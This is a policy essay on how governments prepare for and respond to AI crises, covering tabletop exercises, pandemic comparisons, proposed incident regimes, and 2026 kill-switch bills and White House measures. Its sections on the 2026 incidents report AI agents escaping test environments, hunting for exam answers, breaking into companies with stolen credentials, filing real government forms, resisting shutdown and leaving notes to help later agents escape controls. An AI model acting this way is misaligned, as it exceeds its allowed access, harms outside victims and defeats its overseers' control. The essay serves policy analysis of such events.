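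Fear of losing ground to China dominated a different scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). China starts a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has already built such a system and asks for government support. Players could not check either claim. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players often proposed investment and looser energy rules. Those who believed that the first country to succeed would keep its advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

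*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong model. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost whatever influence it had gained by working with one company.

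*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, that simulated a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The players' highest priority was better detection of outbreaks. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or target the people who might misuse them.

### What a game leaves out

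These exercises are good at finding gaps. If one group after another asks which machines the government can shut down and nobody can answer, the government probably doesn't know. The exercises are much weaker evidence of what a government would decide, because players can order a shutdown without putting anyone out of work or losing an election. Only 17 of the 50 players in the robot scenario were current or former officials, and the organisers picked many players for their knowledge of AI or interest in it. The organisers also settled the question of attribution by announcing the answer in the second turn. Girven says the purpose of the exercises is to prepare for a crisis and doesn't claim that they predict one.

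Smith and colleagues suggest giving some future players a way to identify the attacker quickly. Comparing them with the other players would give better evidence of what delays agreement. If they agreed on a response much sooner, attribution would look like the main obstacle. If they still struggled to agree, authority or fear of China might matter more.

Exercises can also be used to persuade lawmakers. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have been privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think a large cyberattack is the most likely trigger. The companies do not expect Congress to regulate them now, but they want to shape the laws it would turn to after a catastrophe, and much of their effort goes into educating members of Congress. OpenAI said that it runs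 preparedness exercises and does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that cybersecurity companies and officials have used frightening scenarios in this way for thirty years. RAND published one in 1996 in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States. Lawson notes that in the actual war of 2026, cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson still thinks contingency planning is worthwhile. The companies' planning also makes sense under Kingdon's theory, because a draft that legislators already know has an advantage when a policy window opens. If safety advocates wait until the incident to explain their own proposals, legislators may already be familiar with the companies' drafts.

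### Two exercises and the pandemic that followed

COVID-19 allows a rare comparison between exercises and a real crisis. In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, hospitals, local authorities and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day response to an imaginary influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons.

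The government set up a board in 2017 to act on the findings. It then moved the board's staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, so the board did not meet for about a year from late 2018. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the 22 lessons. It did not publish the report until that October, so for four years voters had little reason to ask what the government had done about it.

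The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, and the organisers projected 110 million infections and 586,000 deaths in the United States. A draft report that October described confusion over money, supplies and who was in charge. The first American case of COVID-19 came three months later, which left too little time to fix much.

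| Exercise | Problem it exposed | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Care homes might not cope if hospitals sent them patients to free beds | English hospitals sent about 25,000 patients to care homes in a month, many of them untested |
| Crimson Contagion | Federal agencies were unsure who led the response | The disaster agency, FEMA, took over from the health department in mid-March |
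| Crimson Contagion | States did not know how to get scarce equipment from Washington | States bid against one another for masks and ventilators |

Both exercises predicted real problems, but too few were fixed before the pandemic. The exercises also missed a great deal. Cygnus began seven weeks into its imagined outbreak, when the virus was already widespread, so the players did not practise stopping it, and they did not rehearse a national lockdown. Participants in Alice, a smaller British exercise earlier in 2016, had dealt with a coronavirus and discussed contact tracing and quarantine, but Britain still entered 2020 with a plan for influenza. The government eventually imposed a lockdown, which was far more drastic than anything considered in Cygnus, so AI exercises may also underestimate how far a government would go.

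An exercise in South Korea had better results. On December 17, 2019, about two dozen of the country's disease specialists played out a scenario in which a family returned from China with pneumonia from an unknown coronavirus. They worked out how to test for it and used the method weeks later, when real suspected cases appeared, according to a March 2020 Reuters report. The exercise was small and lucky in its timing. But the participants were the people who would do the testing, they could change their own procedures without permission, and the law passed after MERS let regulators approve tests quickly. Acting on most of the Cygnus lessons, by contrast, required money or cooperation from several departments.

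### Scoring countries in advance

In October 2019 the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, following international norms and managing wider risks such as political instability. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. By the end of 2020 each had a COVID-19 death rate more than 200 times that of New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

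Several early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to report *more* deaths. This comparison is unfair to rich countries, which have older populations and count deaths more carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a virus infects 10% of people in two countries and kills 4% of infected people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 would lose 880 people per million. One where 3% are over 65 would lose about 217, and if it recorded only a third of those deaths, it would report about 72. The older country's reported death rate would be about twelve times higher, although both had contained the virus equally well.

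In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the index, found that countries with higher scores tended to do better once the analysis adjusted for age and used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. But a large international comparison in *The Lancet* in 2022, which also adjusted for age, had found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections. It found that trust in government and in other people mattered more.

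The index was probably useful for comparing countries worldwide, since many lack basic laboratories, but a poor guide to which well-equipped countries would act in time. It scored countries on whether they had a plan or a laboratory, without measuring whether their leaders would use them early. The overall score for the United States also obscured its rank of 175th for access to healthcare. A ranking of countries' AI preparedness would have the same problem if it gave points for having a safety institute and a written plan.

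### A regime for AI incidents

Exercises and scores can show that preparation is missing, but someone still has to design it. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a three-phase legal system for frontier models.

In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If a hobbyist used the model to break into a test server, the developer would have to report it even if nobody was harmed.

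In the rapid response phase, the developer tells a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency coordinates emergency containment if necessary. In the third phase, the agency gets access to the model and the company's documents to find the cause. It can then make all relevant developers improve their safeguards, including those that had no incident.

Ortega bases the proposal on existing American systems. Nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency. In biology, the National Institutes of Health oversees genetic engineering, and a separate federal programme controls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules, partly so that investigators can criticise the regulator. Ortega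 would give both jobs to one agency, which might be reluctant to find that its own oversight had failed.

The great merit of the definition of an incident is that it would cover near misses like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977. But a developer who made fewer or vaguer claims would have fewer incidents to report, so the agency would need the power to reject a weak case. The proposal also covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were working on an internal evaluation. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too. Even then, the 24 hours would start only on discovery, and OpenAI took a week to notice the break-in.

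In an earlier review, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how prepared the federal government was for a model escaping control, a foreign theft of a model's weights, and a user getting past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors like the NRC's, an AI emergency unit and regular drills.

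Part of their first scenario, in which AI systems speed up AI research and look increasingly able to hack out of a secure environment, has since happened. AI systems wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved by May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Staff losses have since weakened the White House pandemic office, which Wasil and colleagues cited as an example of federal preparedness, and CISA, which they suggested could conduct the interviews. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report some information, and federal guidance on AI incidents followed in October 2026.

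### Powers, triggers and drafts

Governments can prepare for a crisis by giving an agency powers in advance, agreeing on what would trigger their use, or drafting a law and keeping it ready.

Powers granted in advance save the most time, because officials can act without a new vote. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right power depends on whether an AI system is resisting. If many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow cause an accident, an automatic circuit breaker may be enough. American stock exchanges already have one, which pauses trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. An AI system that is working against its operators will adapt, so the government needs a series of increasingly harsh steps that senior officials authorise one at a time, from closer monitoring to cutting networks and, in the worst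 case, switching off electricity.

Gruetzemacher thinks leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that people will still have food, medicine and emergency power. If so, ordinary work on backup supplies could speed up a response to AI, even though it does nothing to AI itself. This view fits the robot exercise, where the players asked what their own emergency measures would do to society. None of these powers would help much against a model that criminals run on their own computers, as the European officials found in their second turn.

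Triggers address the delay over whether an event counts as a crisis, but if real crises are rare, many of the alarms will be false. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 worrying events are real emergencies, and a trigger catches 90% of those but also goes off in 5% of the other cases. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms will be real. An automatic response therefore has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as pausing one system for a few hours. For more disruptive responses, officials should be required to meet and decide when the trigger goes off. A developer may also be tempted to stay just below a fixed trigger, so the agency should be able to act on other evidence.

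Draft laws are slower to use but need less agreement beforehand. After Cygnus, Britain drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which officials later turned into the Coronavirus Act of 2020. This is one reason Parliament could pass such a long law in four days, and the draft may have been the most useful result of the exercise. But England's lockdown used a public health law from 1984, so ministers already had the main power they needed. Drafting a law in advance can save weeks of writing, but it doesn't stop ministers from hesitating to act.

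Barnett and Scher's proposed Off Switch for frontier AI would go furthest. They argue that people can support the ability to order a halt even if they see no need for one, which is reasonable if they trust whoever would give the order.

### The danger of standing powers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government slow it at every company except one it favours. In two of RAND's robot exercises, players raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in large numbers of networked products. For example, a hacker could use such a switch to turn off a delivery robot, or officials could use one to turn off a protester's phone.

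Democracies can misuse emergency powers too. The UK's Coronavirus Act let police detain people who might be infectious. Prosecutors reviewed the first 200-plus charges under the act and found that every one was a mistake, mostly because police had used the power on people with no sign of infection.

One reply is to keep the powers narrow. Ortega would put little burden on developers whose models pose no threat to national security and increase the agency's role only as models become more dangerous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also recommends giving citizens and civil society their own AI tools to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. Existing emergency laws include other limits, such as the expiry date on TSA's directives and the outside approval the Fed needs for emergency loans. A law on AI could similarly let a regulator suspend a particular model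 for 30 days if a second official agrees. The regulator would have to publish its reasons, and the developer would get a quick hearing in court.

Whether emergency powers end depends heavily on how such limits are written. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a president's emergency by a vote of both houses. After a 1983 Supreme Court decision on such votes, Congress changed the law so that the president could veto the result. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 lasted more than four decades because each president renewed it every year. By contrast, the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act were set to expire after two years unless ministers extended them, and most did expire.

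Emergency powers over AI should therefore end unless the legislature votes to keep them. Ordinary safety rules should instead remain in force until repealed, because of the industry lobbying that Coffee describes. A government that wants both speed and lasting protection would need an emergency law that lets a regulator stop a dangerous model immediately and a permanent law that governs such models after the emergency.

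## The AI incidents of 2026 and the response in Washington

In 2026 American officials had to respond to real AI agents acting without instructions, a situation that players in RAND's exercises had to imagine. Four leading AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. There were no reported deaths, but many people saw the break-ins as a sign of worse to come. The incidents were therefore the first direct test of whether an AI warning shot produces decisive government action.

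### From Mythos to the training pause

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had escaped its test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The blogger digitalspirits complains in *What Makes a Warning Shot?* that developments like this drew little or no reaction from the media or policymakers. That seems truer of the public than of officials, because in June the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. It is unclear how much the April announcement influenced that decision.

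Saunders's *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* relays a Reuters timeline of the next incident, the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went looking for the answers. They broke into Hugging Face in an intrusion that lasted from July 11 to July 13. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had hacked it. OpenAI's staff noticed clues that weekend, and the company admitted its role on July 21.

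Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three more break-ins, or about one for every 47,000 runs. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the table's disclosures up to late September, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the two from October.

| Disclosed | Company | What its models did |
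|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Broke into three organisations during security tests |
| August 5 | Meta | Reached the internet during a security test and hacked a company |
| September 18 | Google | Broke into three companies during a security test in May |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Used several US government websites in unexpected ways |
| October | Anthropic | Filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, and sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police |

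Some of these disclosures probably involve the same fault. The startup Irregular ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models broke into companies, and its spokesperson said Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. The visa applications were unrelated to the hacking tests. Anthropic's model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted it.

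The public learned of most of these incidents late. Google confirmed the May break-ins only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Anthropic's model sent its false tip in July, and the company did not notice until late September. In Birkland's theory, events have the most influence when officials and the public learn about them at the same time. The 2026 incidents became public one by one, often through accounts from the companies responsible.

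OpenAI imposed the toughest restrictions on itself. On September 26, a day after disclosing its agents' contacts with government websites, it paused the training of its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company presented both as its own decisions, so it could reverse them at any time.

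### Congress before the election

The day after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill was probably already in draft, as Kingdon would expect. According to Klonick, it covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, for models that took at least $100 million of computing to train. These companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The maximum penalty is $20 million a day, so 25 days of violations could cost a company $500 million, the same amount as the bill's revenue threshold.

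Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised the practical objection that a clever model might resist shutdown by copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch. Researchers have already caught models trying all three.

By mid-September, members of Congress had several other proposals:

- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks that covered catastrophic risks. Their bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.
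- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers that included loss of control.
- Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a kill switch that companies would control themselves.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wanted to ban superintelligence.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley proposals.

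Republican leaders saw little need for a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill, though, with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Ted Cruz. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said it was the only bill with a chance before 2027. But on September 15 Thune would not predict that it would advance, and several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day.

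On September 16, Kennedy tried to get around the lack of time by asking for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could mean more delay. Paul's concern about the bill's breadth was reasonable, but a threshold like the one in the Lieu–Moran bill could have addressed it.

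On September 29 Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried the same procedure with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. This time Cruz objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator's objection was enough to block each bill, so these defeats are weak evidence of how a vote would have gone. Party leaders could have scheduled a vote but did not.

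AI bills also stalled in the House. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That week the House did pass a bill on how utilities charge data centres for new power, which fits the evidence that voters' alarm about AI turned most easily into pressure over data centres. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the election recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but Congress recessed without passing them.

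In mid-September, Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) called the window before the election "essentially shut." By September 29, their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill in time. Kingdon's theory helps explain the failure. Congress had a problem that everyone was discussing and plenty of drafts, but its leaders weren't willing to act, and no proposal had emerged that most members could support.

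### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to try to stop their tools from accessing other systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

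Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The Accord mentions future laws or regulations but not what they might contain.

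The Accord was still a real change of position for a president who had called the issue a hoax two weeks earlier. He may have preferred a voluntary agreement because he wanted data centres built faster, feared losing ground to China, and led a movement that the industry was helping to fund. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who attended the White House meeting, gave $25 million with his wife to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025.

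Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition unchanged. The order was prompt and is binding on agencies, but it does nothing about safety.

The administration then responded more directly to the incidents. In early October, Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents immediately and promptly repair any damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so the task force had to rely on the companies' cooperation or on whatever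 pressure the White House could apply.

The next day, NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Cases in which a hacker tricks a model into misbehaving belong in a different category. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the underlying cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

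This was the federal government's best-targeted action of 2026. It covers events inside a company's own tests, where most of the known break-ins began, and it might have brought a near miss like the one at Davis-Besse to the attention of other operators. Hoefer points out that companies have a reason to leave the most useful details out of voluntary reports. A candid report shows what the company knew and when, which regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs would all like to see.

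On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the Accord. Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027, so the auditors' early work will depend heavily on what each company asks them to check.

### Whether the government already approves new models

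Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December review, that requiring government approval before a model's release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, Washington's response has been much stronger than the Accord suggests.

There is good evidence that officials have delayed or stopped releases. Klonick recounts that in June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, and a few weeks later Anthropic paused the release of its Fable 5 and Mythos models. Hawley said in September that the administration was already testing models informally, and he wanted a law to make sure the testing continued.

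The government's authority for this rests on voluntary cooperation and export law. An executive order of June 2 led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asked Trump to publish it. Officials can also fall back on export controls, which are stronger. These restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and a company can hardly offer a model to the public online while keeping every foreigner away from it. A developer that refuses a voluntary request therefore has to consider whether an export order will follow. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued in July that export controls had become a de facto kill switch for frontier models, with serious due-process problems.

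So the government approves some models before release, although no statute requires it to. The known cases are few and most date from the summer, so they don't show that every frontier model needs approval, or that officials would reject one because its developer might lose control of it. An informal system can act within days, as the Fed and TSA did in their own fields. But those agencies had written limits on their powers, and outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass a secret review.

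Approval before release would not have prevented the July breach either, because the two models involved broke into Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose release the government had already delayed, and OpenAI had not released the other. The most forceful federal action of the year came in June, before OpenAI's disclosure, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

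### Three stronger bills and a new Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. By early December, three broad bills on frontier models had been proposed. Hashim and colleagues consider two of them, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, the strongest yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

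| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A model needs a licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, tests before internal use, and liability for harm to third parties |

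The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. In effect, the government could ban fully automated AI research and development, which no earlier bill had directly addressed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, while the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have overridden them for three years. That is a large shift in a few months, although Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in its new version.

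The election improved these bills' chances mainly by changing who decides which bills get hearings and votes. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump can still veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Voters also did not clearly ask for these measures, since few named AI as the issue that decided their vote.

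Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the election, possibly because investors expected tougher policy. Smith links the fall to the new Congress. If that link is right, legislators have already seen some of the costs that Downs expected to turn people against a reform.

The SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. In that time, at the slower of Barnett's two rates, the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability would fall from 100,000 to about 19,000. At the faster rate, it would fall to about 215, which inspectors would struggle to find.

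### Runaway machines or careless companies

Nobody disputed that OpenAI's models had carried out the July breach, but Klonick describes three very different reactions to it. Enthusiasts were impressed, including Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, who found it "quite mind-blowing". People who fear that AI could cause human extinction saw a warning come true, and the campaign group ControlAI renewed its call for an international ban on superintelligence. Many security experts blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' guardrails for the test. One called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

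Klonick agrees with the security experts and argues that OpenAI's announcement also served as an advertisement. The company described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, which made poor engineering sound like proof of a powerful product shortly before a planned sale of shares. Politicians who accept this story look for ways to stop an overpowering machine, such as a kill switch. In her view, the breach showed that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its containment, with no outside oversight, no duty to disclose the danger beforehand and no clear liability. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of containment and testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. She also warns that poorly chosen rules would be hard to undo, like those that led to cookie notices on websites.

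The timing of the intrusion supports her doubts about kill switches. It ended on July 13, but OpenAI's staff didn't notice the first clues until around July 18, so nobody would have known to use a switch in time to stop it. The Lieu–Moran bill would have required a report afterwards, which is closer to what she wants.

The same dispute affects the investigations of the breach by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. It argues that they should look at how the company designed the test and what its managers decided. They could start with the New York Times report of September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety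 warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

Delangue did not ask for new rules, even though his company was the victim. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he argued existing cybersecurity laws are probably enough. The best-known victim was grateful to the company responsible, whereas reformers after other disasters have often had angry victims on their side.

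By OpenAI's account, the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, which is hacking by any ordinary definition. Some critics of the hype go too far, such as Higgins (2026), who says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that later reporting showed agents without proper restrictions following a logical path to an outside server, rather than "hacking".

The security expert Bruce Schneier is more convincing in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). He calls the breach a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but he also thinks it matters for AI models in general, because they can do what people ask in ways nobody expects or wants. The later incidents fit this view. Better containment would probably have prevented most of them, as Klonick would say, but models from several companies went beyond their tasks,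 and more capable models will be harder to contain.

Her remedies, such as an independent audit of containment, are useful whether the problem is sloppy engineering or escaping models. The SAFE AI Act includes some of what she asked for in July, such as liability and tests that apply to internal use, so her criticism that politicians chose the wrong target is much stronger against the kill-switch bills than against that Act.

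### Whether five months is long enough

By early December, fewer than five months had passed since OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. Congress passed Dodd-Frank 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole. The 2026 incidents also came just before an election, and Congress was away for most of the autumn.

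A short wait should change a forecast only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all warning shots eventually lead to decisive action, a fifth of them within five months and nine in ten within two years. After five months without decisive action, the chance that it will eventually come falls only from 50% to about 44%. After two years without it, the chance is about 9%. December 2026 is therefore too early to give up on Congress.

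The trend is also mildly encouraging. Downs expected interest to fade once people saw how much they would have to give up to solve the problem, but the leading proposals became stricter between July and December. Baumgartner and Jones would not be surprised to see four months of failed bills before a larger change.

But governments have sometimes acted decisively in less time than this. TSA issued binding rules 20 days after criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, and Congress passed the 1962 drug law less than three months after the thalidomide story reached the front page. The promptness test also depends on how fast the danger grows, and AI has changed more in five months than banks did in the years it took to write the Volcker rule. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, a year after the breach, most of its rules would not apply until January 2029.

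The incidents were also mild. A few companies and agencies suffered break-ins, and most people noticed no effect on their own lives. A weak response to these events doesn't show that governments would respond weakly to an AI system that killed hundreds of people. It is better evidence that governments won't act decisively on small, early warnings, which leave the most time to respond.

### The federal response by the five tests

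| Measure | Prompt | Binding | Aimed at the cause | Large enough | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June | Yes | Yes | Partly; they restrict access to a model but not a developer's own tests | Only for the models affected | Depends on the administration |
| Accord, September | Yes | No | Partly | No | Too early to say |
| Incident-reporting practices, October | Yes | No | Yes | No; they help people learn but don't limit what developers build | Too early to say |
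| Deadlines for auditors and standards, December | Fairly | Not by law | Partly | Depends on the standards | Too early to say |
| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | Not yet law | Would be | Mostly; SAFE AI covers internal use | SAFE AI comes closest | Would need another law to undo |

By early December, no federal measure had met all five tests. The executive branch moved much faster than Congress, as it had in 2008 and after the Colonial Pipeline attack. But in those cases agencies had clear legal powers suited to the emergency. For AI, the administration had export controls, which Congress designed to keep technology away from foreigners, and otherwise relied on persuasion. The next president could drop the Accord and the incident-reporting practices without asking Congress.

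The first test of the voluntary approach will be whether the six companies hire auditors by the December 31 deadline. The White House has no obvious way to punish a company that misses it, apart from the export powers it used on Anthropic. Even if all six meet the deadline, the public will learn little unless the auditors can examine internal tests and publish what they find.

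## How American states and other governments responded in 2026

State and foreign governments heard about the same break-ins as the federal government but had different laws to use. State attorneys general could enforce consumer protection laws against AI companies. The European Union had a law on AI models, and it gained the power to punish developers under that law 12 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach.

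### State attorneys general and consumer law

On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. All 15 were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. In the letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) published, they told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including any notes its agents had left to help later agents escape the company's controls. They also told it to protect whistleblowers, and to stop all internal tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show it ran them safely.

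A letter can't force a company to do any of this, although a court may penalise a company that destroys records after such a warning. The demand to stop testing could also backfire, because developers use these tests to find out how dangerous a model is. A company that stopped testing for long might release a dangerous model without knowing it. A pause while OpenAI repaired its containment was easier to defend.

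The attorneys general suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. The federal computer crime law fits the breach badly, because prosecutors have to prove that someone intentionally got into a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that when an AI system acts by itself, no responsible party is easy to identify. Consumer protection laws don't require proof of a break-in. They generally let a state investigate a company that misleads its customers, for example by calling an unsafe product safe, and ask a court to make it stop. But they don't fit well either, because the July breach happened in an internal test and the victim was another company.

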